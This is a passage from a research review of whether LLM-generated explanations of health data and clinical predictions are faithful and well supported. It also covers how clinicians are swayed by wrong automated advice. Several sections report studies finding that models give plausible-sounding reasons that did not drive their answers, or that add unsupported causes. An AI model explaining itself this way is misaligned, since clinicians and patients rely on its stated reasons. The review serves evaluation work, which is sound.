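|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.168 | 0.098 | 42% |
| GLOBEM | 0.139 | 0.083 | 40% |
| CollegeExperience | 0.142 | 0.090 | 37% |

A score of 0.168 corresponds to 2.7 of the 16 items, and the bounded averages correspond to between 1.3 and 1.6.

These averages don't show how many explanations overreach. A mean of 0.15 could result from two or three faults in every text, or from seven faults in a third of the texts and none in the rest. With open prompts, the average share of the three causal items marked "yes" was 0.394 in StudentLife, 0.325 in CollegeExperience and 0.295 in GLOBEM. Each text scores at most 1 on this measure, so at least 39%, 32% and 29% of the texts had a causal fault. The true shares are probably higher, since few texts are likely to have all three faults.

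Causes were the largest group in every dataset, followed by confidence (0.23 to 0.26) and diagnosis (0.17 to 0.22). A model typically described the unusual day correctly, then attributed it to something like stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

Missing context scored below 0.04, and there were almost no timing errors. But the models had little opportunity to make either mistake, because their input included a summary of the missing data and a note that the unusual day was the last of the three. Timing errors could be more common in texts that cover a year.

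The models differed greatly.

| Model | StudentLife, open → bounded | GLOBEM, open → bounded | CollegeExperience, open → bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |

GPT-5-nano overreached most with the open prompt. The bounded prompt cut its overreach score by about 60%, but cut Qwen's by only 6% to 18%. A developer who changes the model therefore has to retest the prompt.

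Llama's low scores are harder to interpret because the audit did not measure whether its texts told a reader anything useful. With the fullest evidence from GLOBEM and the open prompt, it averaged 0.016, or about one fault in every four texts. Zhu and colleagues describe it as more conservative than the others, but a small model like this might also just repeat a long table of data.

### More evidence and stricter rules

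Giving models more facts did not consistently reduce guessing. With open prompts, the average score in StudentLife was 0.170 with the least evidence and 0.168 with the most. It fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, but Llama accounted for most of each drop. GPT-5-nano's score rose slightly in all three datasets, for example from 0.193 to 0.215 in GLOBEM.

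Extra context can give a model more causes to choose from. If a student has one deadline every week, a three-day window will include a deadline 3/7 of the time, or 43%, even if deadlines have no effect on the student. A model that attributes a bad day to any deadline in the window will produce a plausible explanation for nearly half of this student's bad days. StudentLife, the only dataset with the students' own deadlines, also had the highest average score with open prompts.

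Stricter rules sometimes made the scores worse. With the fullest evidence from CollegeExperience, Llama's score rose from 0.016 to 0.026 under the bounded prompt, an increase of 67% but only one extra fault in every six texts. Its score also rose with the two larger amounts of evidence in GLOBEM. This is possibly because the bounded prompt requires observations to be separated from interpretations, so a model that would otherwise have listed the numbers may add an interpretation to fill the second part. The "possible implications" part of the texts by Civitarese and Bettini carries a similar risk.

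### How reliable the scores are

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, filled in the checklist for all 14,922 texts. Two of the authors independently scored a sample of 100. They agreed on whether a text contained any overreach in 75% of cases. They agreed on individual items 86.3% of the time, which still leaves about two disagreements per text, roughly as many as the number of items the judge marked in an average text. The two authors' total scores correlated strongly (0.82), so they had similar views on which texts were worse.

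These figures show how well two people agreed. Zhu and colleagues do not report how well the judge agreed with either of them, although the two authors took their sample from texts the judge had scored, so the comparison would have needed no further rating. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the judge was much stricter or more lenient than a person, which would make the averages too high or too low.

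The judge's input also included a column identifying the prompt behind each text, which could have made the judge more lenient toward texts from the bounded prompt. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because a general preference for bounded texts should have helped Qwen about as much as GPT-5-nano. Removing the column would have eliminated this possible bias.

The rates also may not apply to clinical summaries, because the data come from students and no clinician read the texts. All three models are small, and stronger ones might follow the rules better or write more persuasive stories. The audit is better evidence that this fault is common and measurable than of how often it would occur in a hospital's own system.

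### Why "may suggest stress" can still overreach

Zhu and colleagues point out that a cautious phrase doesn't supply missing evidence. Whether short sleep suggests stress depends on how much more common short sleep is on stressful days:

odds of stress after seeing the data = odds before × (chance of the data with stress / chance of the data without stress).

If the two chances are equal, the data don't change the odds of stress. Writing "may suggest" instead of "shows" weakens the claim but still implies that the data are evidence of stress.

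Even a watch's "stress" score may be very weak evidence that a person feels stressed. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, studied 781 students who wore a Garmin watch for three months and answered questions four times a day. When a student's reported stress was one standard deviation higher, the watch's stress score was only 0.026 standard deviations higher. If we treat this as a correlation between two normally distributed measures, a watch score above the student's usual level raises the chance that the student feels more stressed than usual from 50% to about 51%.

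The corresponding figure for the watch's sleep duration and the student's rating of sleep quality was higher, at 0.26, which would raise the chance from 50% to 58%. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in college students, describes another study in which the Garmin stress score was associated with positive moods but not with tense negative ones. A text that reports a high watch stress score is therefore faithful to the data, but there is almost no support for adding "which may suggest that she felt stressed".

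Doctors may also read a hedge as stronger than its writer intended. Da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, asked 50 referring physicians at a Brazilian cancer centre to rate terms from radiology reports from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour).

| Term | Average position | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 8.65 | 4–10 |
| Probably | 8.03 | 6–9 |
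| Possible | 7.79 | 5–9 |
| Suggestive | 7.59 | 5–10 |

Taken literally, "consistent with stress" means only that the data do not rule stress out, but these physicians placed "consistent" above "probably". The bounded prompt recommends "is consistent with" for sparse evidence, so a doctor could take this cautious phrase as strong support. Readers may not interpret the words in a behavioural summary exactly as they would in a radiology report, but the wide ranges are still a reason for caution. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* also describes large differences between people: "likely" might mean at least a 50% chance to one reader and at least 75% to another.

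Hedges can be informative when they reflect differences in the evidence. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* found that the more certain a scan report sounded, the more often the patient had appendicitis. The radiologists had based their wording on the scans. An LLM that attaches "may suggest" to every interpretation gives the reader no way to tell a good guess from a poor one. Zhu and colleagues also could not check the LLM's hedges against the truth, because nobody knows why the students had bad days.

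### When a suggested cause is useful

Clinicians want more than a list of readings. Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, built a dashboard for mental health clinicians that pairs each fact with what it might imply. For example, it pairs an earlier bedtime with a possible shift in sleep pattern. Most of the facts come from statistical tests, and GPT-4.1 combines them into short statements. Clicking on a statement opens the charts and notes behind it.

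Sixteen clinicians tried MIND on simulated patients, whose sensor data came from GLOBEM. They also used a version that showed the same data in separate tabs, without the combined statements. All 16 preferred MIND. On a seven-point scale, they rated MIND 5.75 and the other version 3.93 for revealing hidden insights. For supporting decisions, they rated MIND 5.68 and the other version 4.62.

These are opinions, and the researchers did not grade the clinicians' conclusions or count how often the statements went beyond the evidence. An interesting but unsupported implication could also score highly for revealing something hidden. Part of the system had to produce at least 15 "clinically relevant" insights, of which it kept four to six. Another part had to write an insight even when the tests found no significant change. These requirements make a model more likely to present ordinary variation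 as meaningful.

The clinicians who helped design MIND wanted non-diagnostic wording and links to the raw data. One objected to the sentence "Sleep disturbances co-occur with high negative affect and digital rumination" and asked for something more descriptive. "Digital rumination" describes phone use as a state of mind, so the revised text described variable bedtimes and awakenings instead. Several of the 16 testers said they trusted the system more because they could check the data. But two, including one who said "I trust AI fully," seemed to trust it too much.

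A link to the chart lets a clinician confirm that bedtime changed, but not why. To check a suggested cause, clinicians usually need to ask the patient. They are better placed to do this than the software, so banning every hypothesis would be too strict. Suggestions should still be informative. Psychiatrists already know that stress can disturb sleep, so mentioning it after every bad night doesn't help them.

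Giving the model another person's data tests whether its suggestion depends on the patient's own. *LENS* (2025) describes a system that writes about symptoms of depression and anxiety from sensor data. When its developers shuffled the sensor data between people, the language scores stayed the same, but a measure of clinical agreement fell by 20.1%. The developers interpret this drop as evidence that the system uses the sensor data. The result also suggests that much of the agreement did not depend on whose data the system received. If a model still suggests stress as a cause after such a swap, it probably did not base that suggestion on the patient's readings.

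Separating the summary from the guesses makes them easier to challenge. *Vital Insight* (2024), an interface for experts who study personal tracking data, shows summaries, inferences and questions generated by an LLM. For the student who slept nearly 14 hours, a text in this style could be:

> On 21 April, recorded activity was far below the student's usual level, and recorded sleep was 13.9 hours. The data do not show why. The student may have been ill or may have left the phone at home.

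The checklist has no separate category for open questions, so a strict judge might count the question about illness as an unsupported cause, even though a clinician would have good reason to ask it. The question about the phone is even more useful. StudentLife tracked both activity and sleep through the phone, so a phone left on a desk all day could explain both readings, and the student could easily confirm whether that happened.

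## Explaining a risk prediction: the clinician's reasons and the model's own

A text about a risk score has to explain what the software did as well as what happened to the patient. Suppose a hospital scores every patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sends an alert when the score reaches 6. One patient's score rises from 4 to 9, and the alert reads:

> High risk of sepsis. Temperature is 38.9 °C and heart rate is 118 bpm.

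Both numbers are correct, and any doctor would accept them as reasons to suspect sepsis. But the score may have risen because a doctor ordered antibiotics ten minutes earlier. The text would then report the data accurately but misstate why the model raised the score, and the doctor would not realise that the alert mostly repeats their own suspicion.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a score that hundreds of US hospitals adopted, probably relied partly on clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays, measuring the chance that a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not. Guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.87 using all scores up to discharge, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis,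 and 0.47 using only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids or a related test. Some of the fall may reflect how little data exists early in a stay, but the model also used antibiotics as a predictor, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). That paper found that the second version does much better before clinicians act, at 0.80 to 0.90 across four health systems. More than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025.

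### Scoring explanations against specialists' criteria

One way to judge an explanation is to ask whether a specialist would give the same reasons. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) scores this automatically on seven tasks, including sepsis prediction. In the sepsis task, an LLM reads the records from a patient's first two hours in an emergency department, predicts whether the patient is at high risk of sepsis within 12 hours, and explains its answer. The test has 100 patients, half of them at high risk.

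The researchers first had an OpenAI model search the literature and draft a list of criteria for each task. Specialists then corrected the lists, but left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. They may simply have agreed with the drafts, although it is also easier to approve a reasonable list than to notice what it lacks. The sepsis list has nine criteria:

- an age of 65 or over
- at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as fever and a fast heart rate
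- high scores on any of three standard scales of illness (one criterion for each)
- raised lactate in the blood
- a heart rate at least as high as the systolic blood pressure
- low blood pressure
- antibiotics or blood cultures within the first two hours

Another LLM, GPT-5-mini, does the scoring. It splits the explanation into single claims and merges repetitions. It then rejects any claim that the data do not support or that does not help explain the prediction. Next it groups the remaining claims by criterion and decides whether each group matches its criterion completely (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). A claim receives the best mark of any group it belongs to, and a rejected claim receives 0. The score is the average over all *n* claims:

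score = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *n*.

A hypothetical explanation reads, "The patient is 71, has a temperature of 38.9 °C and a heart rate of 118 bpm, looks distressed and has a high platelet count."

| Claim | Reason for the mark | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 71 | Matches the age criterion | 1 |
| Temperature 38.9 °C | Matches the inflammation criterion together with the heart rate | 1 |
| Heart rate 118 bpm | Matches the inflammation criterion together with the temperature | 1 |
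| Looks distressed | Does not appear in the data | 0 |
| High platelet count | The relevant criterion concerns low counts | 0 |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. Without the heart rate, it would fall to 1.5/4, or 0.38, because the criterion requires two signs and the temperature alone would match only partly.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six LLMs with four prompts each. Average sepsis scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.56, compared with 0.63 to 0.92 for most results in psychology. More elaborate prompts, such as one requiring step-by-step reasoning, did not consistently help. Models that gave more expert-like reasons were not consistently more accurate. The two Gemini models had the highest sepsis scores (0.47 to 0.56) but classified only 55% to 61% of the patients correctly, compared with 61% to 68% for the two GPT models, which scored 0.36 to 0.43.

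### Sound reasoning or familiar wording?

A high T-FIX score shows that a text gives reasons experts recognise, but not that the model used them, because an LLM trained on medical writing can produce the criteria for sepsis however it reached its answer. GPT-5-mini checks whether each claim helps explain the prediction, but only from the data, the prediction and the text. Havaldar and colleagues therefore treat agreement with experts as separate from faithfulness.

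The score also doesn't fully measure whether an explanation gives good medical reasons. Like the consistency scores in the dementia benchmark, it doesn't penalise omissions, so an explanation that mentioned only the patient's age of 71 would score a perfect 1 even if it left out a dangerously high lactate. All nine criteria describe signs of danger, although half of the patients are not at high risk. A sensible explanation of a low risk might cite normal temperature and blood pressure and match none of the criteria, which could account for some of the low scores.

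The antibiotic and blood culture criterion raises the same problem as the Epic score. The benchmark counts a patient as high-risk only if clinicians took a blood culture or gave antibiotics for at least two hours. An LLM can therefore earn credit for both its prediction and its explanation by repeating what clinicians already suspected.

The specialists who reviewed the sepsis results agreed with most of the marks, but objected that the LLMs often cited risk factors, which make sepsis more likely, as if they were diagnostic criteria. They also found real diagnosis more flexible than a set of rules. The two people who checked each example by hand agreed less on sepsis (a kappa of 0.35) than on any other task.

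A small intensive-care study suggests that medically plausible reasons for a prediction can differ from the model's own. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, trained a conventional model to predict deaths and used SHAP to find the three inputs that most influenced each prediction. An LLM then explained the prediction using the patient's data and the predicted risk, but not the SHAP values. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of factors the two lists shared by the number of distinct factors across both. Two lists of three with one factor in common would score 1/5, or 0.2.

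| | One prompt | Four steps, including a guideline check |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the model's main inputs | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Use of clinical guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |

The guideline check brought the explanations closer to clinical reasoning but further from the model's own reasons for its predictions. The comparison covers only 14 patients and one small LLM, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But the low overlap between the explanations and the model's reasons is unsurprising, because the LLM's input didn't show what had driven the prediction.

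When a separate model calculates the risk, developers can tell the LLM how much each factor contributed to the prediction. In *NEURON* (2026), the LLM's explanations covered factors that made up 94% of the total SHAP contributions. When the LLM makes the prediction itself, its stated reasons are the only ones available, so researchers have to test them by changing the input.

### Removing a reason to see whether the answer changes

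For the sepsis alert, such a test could replace each abnormal value with the patient's usual one and calculate the score again. The results might look like this:

| Change to the input | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Heart rate 118 → 76 bpm | 8 |
| Temperature 38.9 → 37.0 °C | 8 |
| Both vital signs changed | 7 |
| Antibiotic order removed | 4 |

The alert would still have gone off with normal vital signs, but not without the antibiotic order. The text therefore gave two minor reasons and left out the decisive one. A more faithful version would add, "The score rose mainly because of the antibiotic order at 14:10."

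*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* applies this idea to six LLMs and 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. Each model chose an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it. The study uses three measures.

*Explanation stability* is how similar a model's explanations are when it answers the same question *n* = 10 times. Software turns each explanation into a list of numbers, *e*, that represents its meaning, and averages the similarity of all 45 pairs:

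stability = [2 / *n*(*n* − 1)] × Σ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ), summed over all pairs *i* < *j*.

*Causal faithfulness* is the share of cited concepts that make a difference. The researchers delete one concept at a time from the question and ask again:

faithfulness = concepts whose removal changes the answer / concepts cited.

*Perturbation stability* is the share of reworded questions, out of three, that receive the original answer.

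In the published example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, and her mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini chose "low parathyroid hormone" and cited five concepts.

| Concept removed | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | No |
| Heart defect | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Yes |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Yes |

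Causal faithfulness is 3/5, or 0.6, but only the first three concepts are findings in the case. The other two are DiGeorge syndrome, which is the model's own diagnosis, and underactive parathyroid glands, which restates its answer. It is unclear what deleting either from the question would mean. If it meant deleting the answer option, the model had to change its answer. Causal faithfulness is 1/3 if only the findings are counted.

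One of the three rewordings also changed the answer, so perturbation stability was 2/3. The printed extract of that rewording has "distinct facial features" in place of the small jaw and cleft palate, so the answer may have changed because of lost detail rather than a harmless change of wording.

### Why were correct answers explained less faithfully?

Across six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. Average faithfulness was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. In the study's interpretation, models often reach correct answers by a shortcut, such as a familiar pattern, and then add reasons that sound plausible. If so, high accuracy is not evidence that a model's explanations are faithful.

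Unstable answers could produce the same result. If a model chooses one option 70% of the time and another 30%, two attempts at the same question will give different answers 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, even when the wording is identical. If the split is 95% to 5%, the figure is 9.5%. Models are more likely to be wrong when their answers vary, so wrong answers would tend to change more often whatever the researchers deleted. The study's data fit this account, since models that answered more consistently had lower faithfulness scores (a correlation of −0.47).

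A control would help separate these explanations. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which concerns predictions about clinical trials, compares deleting the passages a model cited with deleting random passages of the same number and length. It counts only the extra effect of deleting the cited passages as evidence of faithfulness. For 37% of the trials, one LLM, deepseek-v4-flash, gave exactly the same probability before and after all the evidence it had cited was deleted. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* reports no such control, so its 23.3% could include changes unrelated to the concepts.

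The study also warns against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 9%. The concepts cited by a single model also overlapped by only 3% to 14% from one attempt to the next. Either the models' reasons vary widely, or the comparison often fails to recognise the same concept in different words.

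### Reasons that work together

Removing one reason at a time can also make faithful explanations look unfaithful. For example, a rule might raise an alert if the temperature is above 38.5 °C or the heart rate is above 110 bpm. The patient with 38.9 °C and 118 bpm meets both conditions. Changing only one of these values to normal leaves the alert on, so both reasons would fail the test and faithfulness would be 0/2, even though they are the only reasons for the alert and changing both values turns it off.

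*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in real data. The system it describes, Cedar, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict complications and treatment results in young people with diabetes, and lists the values behind each prediction. For type 2 diabetes, only 8% of the cited values moved the predicted probability by at least 0.10 when the researchers hid them one at a time. Hiding the ten most important together moved it by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten random values. The list as a whole therefore reflects what the prediction depends on, although few items change it much on their own.

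Cedar's citations also matched the records in all but 4 of 70,246 values. But the check accepted any number within 0.5 of the true one, so an HbA1c of 6.8% reported as 7.2% would pass, even though the two values fall on opposite sides of 7%, a common treatment target.

Clinicians can test an explanation in practice by checking whether it helps them predict what the system would do with a slightly different patient. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' answers to pairs of cases that differ in certain features, and argues that the models' explanations help with such predictions. This is compatible with the low score in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, because an explanation can be informative even if some items in it are unnecessary.

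### An endocrinologist who did not change any judgement

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps the reader decide. Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a small check of this in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, using REVEAL, a system that predicts type 2 diabetes from doctors' notes. One LLM makes ten predictions, each with an explanation. A smaller LLM scores the credibility of each, and REVEAL takes the majority vote among the highest-scoring predictions. In the main test, REVEAL identified 61% of the patients who later received a diagnosis and correctly predicted no diagnosis for 70% of the others.

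A senior endocrinologist read a patient's last two notes and judged the risk, then read REVEAL's explanation and judged it again. The published cases are these:

| Case | Recorded outcome | Endocrinologist, before and after | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No diabetes | High risk | High risk |
| 2 | Diabetes | High risk | High risk |
| 3a | No diabetes | Low risk | High risk |
| 3b | Diabetes | High risk | Low risk |

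The endocrinologist never changed a judgement. Chaturvedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations are not unduly persuasive, but it could also mean that the explanations added nothing useful.

The cases offer some support for the first reading. In case 3a, REVEAL put a slightly raised glucose result under the heading "Hypertriglyceridemia" (high blood fats) and counted asthma and a cough towards the risk. The endocrinologist noticed the wrong heading and kept their original judgement. In case 3b, REVEAL treated a body mass index of 55.7 as less important because it was not much higher than before, and the endocrinologist again disagreed. But two cases are too few to show how often wrong explanations would mislead a doctor.

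The second reading is even harder to test with these cases. An explanation can improve a yes-or-no judgement only when the doctor is wrong and the system is right, and no case was like that. In case 1 both were wrong according to the record, though the patient may have had undiagnosed diabetes. REVEAL's explanation of that case also wrongly put a body mass index of 33.4 in the second class of obesity, which starts at 35. The endocrinologist did not mention this error in the published comment.

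Recording only "high" or "low" could also have hidden smaller effects. In case 3a, the endocrinologist agreed that the patient's risk was increasing but did not yet consider it high. A percentage might have shown a shift from, say, 20% to 30%. People may also be reluctant to revise a judgement they have just made, so the result might differ for a doctor who sees the explanation first. Larger experiments have tested directly whether wrong explanations mislead clinicians.

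REVEAL's explanations also leave out part of how the system works. The first LLM writes each explanation, but the result depends on scores from the second LLM, which gives no reasons for them. The patient's race may also matter more than a reader would guess. When the prompt included demographic details, the first LLM flagged Black patients at the main hospital 9 percentage points more often than other patients; without those details, the difference was 1 point. An explanation that mentioned only blood pressure and cholesterol could be correct about the patient and still omit this influence.

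The endocrinologist had read the notes first, which was an important protection. Palacios and colleagues gave two specialists only Cedar's list of evidence and its reasoning for 63 cases, deliberately including many that Cedar had got wrong. The specialists usually reached Cedar's conclusion and found the explanations useful, rating them 4.68 and 3.95 out of 5 on average. But both specialists repeated 24 of Cedar's 31 errors, and 29 were repeated by at least one of them. The values Cedar cited were almost all real, so checking them against the record would not have exposed these errors. The specialists would have needed the parts of the record that Cedar had not cited to notice that the prediction was doubtful.

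## Do clinicians notice when the explanation is wrong?

For decades, electrocardiogram (ECG) machines have printed software-generated diagnostic statements, such as "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm), alongside tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors see the statement and the tracing together, so they always have the evidence they need to reject a wrong statement.

### What doctors do with a wrong ECG statement

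*Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reports a randomised experiment in which hospital doctors in training each read ECGs with and without the computer's statement. Cardiologists had determined the correct findings beforehand.

| Computer's statement | Findings identified without seeing it | Findings identified after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
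| Correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Incorrect | 56.7% | 48.3% |

The fall in the second row was not statistically significant, but the doctors clearly adopted the computer's errors. They agreed with an incorrect statement 67.7% of the time when they saw it, and made the same mistake 34.6% of the time when they didn't. The wrong text therefore roughly doubled the error rate. Reporting only the 67.7% would overstate the computer's effect, because many of the doctors would have made the same mistakes anyway.

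A wrong statement can also change the treatment without changing how a doctor reads the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 doctors in specialist training interpreted a single ECG, some of them with a wrong statement. The two groups' readings did not differ, but 30% of those given the wrong statement recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. A study of one ECG may not generalize, but the result suggests that asking clinicians what the data show is not enough to test generated text, because they may answer correctly even when a wrong statement has changed their choice of treatment.

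Doctors also miss errors in routine care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 Swedish primary-care patients whose ECG software had reported one of these two rhythm disorders. The report was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors corrected 53 of these errors and missed 36, and 12 patients received unnecessary drugs against blood clots, which can cause bleeding. The study included only patients with positive reports, so it could not count those whose abnormal rhythm the software had missed. Such omissions may be just as common. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared the software's text with an expert reading for 526 patients and found mistakes in more than a third of cases. Of the faulty texts, 58% missed something and 57% reported something that was not there, so some did both.

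*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* covers 159,630 ECGs and reports that physicians changed about 30% of the automated interpretations. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The paper describes an increasing trend with experience, but these rates rise and then fall. A change isn't necessarily a correction, and without an independent reading of each ECG, nobody can tell whether the group that made the most changes caught more errors or preferred different wording.

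### Biased predictions and heat maps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether an explanation helps clinicians recognise bad advice. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some descriptions came without AI predictions, some with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also receive image-based explanations, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model, and 231 to receive no explanations.

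Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model and its explanations than without AI. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy with the biased model was 61.7%, 11.3 points lower than without AI. Adding explanations to the biased predictions raised accuracy only to 63.9%, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this increase was not significant. The clinicians mostly failed to use the highlighted regions as a warning.

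The study took place in 2022 and January 2023. Its result may not apply to prose explanations. A heat map shows which area a model relied on but not how the model interpreted it, so to notice an error, the reader has to know that the area is irrelevant. A sentence such as "oxygen saturation fell to 79%" is much easier to check. But prose can also give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which a heat map can't.

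Experience gives clinicians some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

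| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The suggestions were categories without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether fluent text makes automation bias worse. This is plausible according to the review, which found no study that tested it directly.

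### Planted errors in advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that used real LLM text. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included practice in evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, using ordinary reference material and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the reasoning.

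| | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three patients for whom the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those patients, and all six cases were about equally hard, the physicians whose advice included planted errors named the right diagnosis for about 62% of the patients with flawed advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). The effect on those who read the advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

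Flawed ChatGPT advice evidently still affected the physicians after the course. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice.

### Does a written reason make a wrong answer more convincing?

To answer this, an experiment has to show the same wrong answer with and without a text explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They first asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Each participant received one of four kinds of support, chosen at random: the AI's prediction with its confidence,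 or the prediction with a heat map, with similar images, or with an explanation from the LLM GPT-4V.

| Support | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM explanation made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. It still produced the highest average accuracy, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the plain prediction, the explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects were the same for a less accurate AI, the explanation would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). A developer who looked only at the average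 could therefore approve an explanation that makes people more likely to follow the AI's errors.

The quality of the explanations, which three dermatologists rated for correctness and informativeness, mattered less than one would hope. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people still did about 12 points better with LLM text than with a heat map.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin disease. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on the accuracy of their first choice, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. A group of 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more.

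That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy by much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would score the same. The physicians also didn't follow the AI very closely when it was right. It was correct in about 79% of cases, but with its help their first choice was correct in only about 33%. Their three choices together contained the right answer about 60% of the time, up from 16%, so they often seem to have put the AI's suggestion second or third. They may have done the same with its wrong suggestions, which a measure of accuracy wouldn't show. The radiologists in the mammography experiment were much more accurate to begin with, and their accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong.

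The LLM text improved the physicians' accuracy no more than the plain prediction did, but their confidence matched their accuracy better with the text (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This is useful because doctors who recognize when they may be wrong are more likely to order a test or ask a colleague.

The form of the text also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group had no help. The others read GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

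| Text from GPT-4 | Patients correctly diagnosed by GPT-4 | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 of 20 | 25% to 31% |
| List of five (first item) | 13 of 20 | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 30% |

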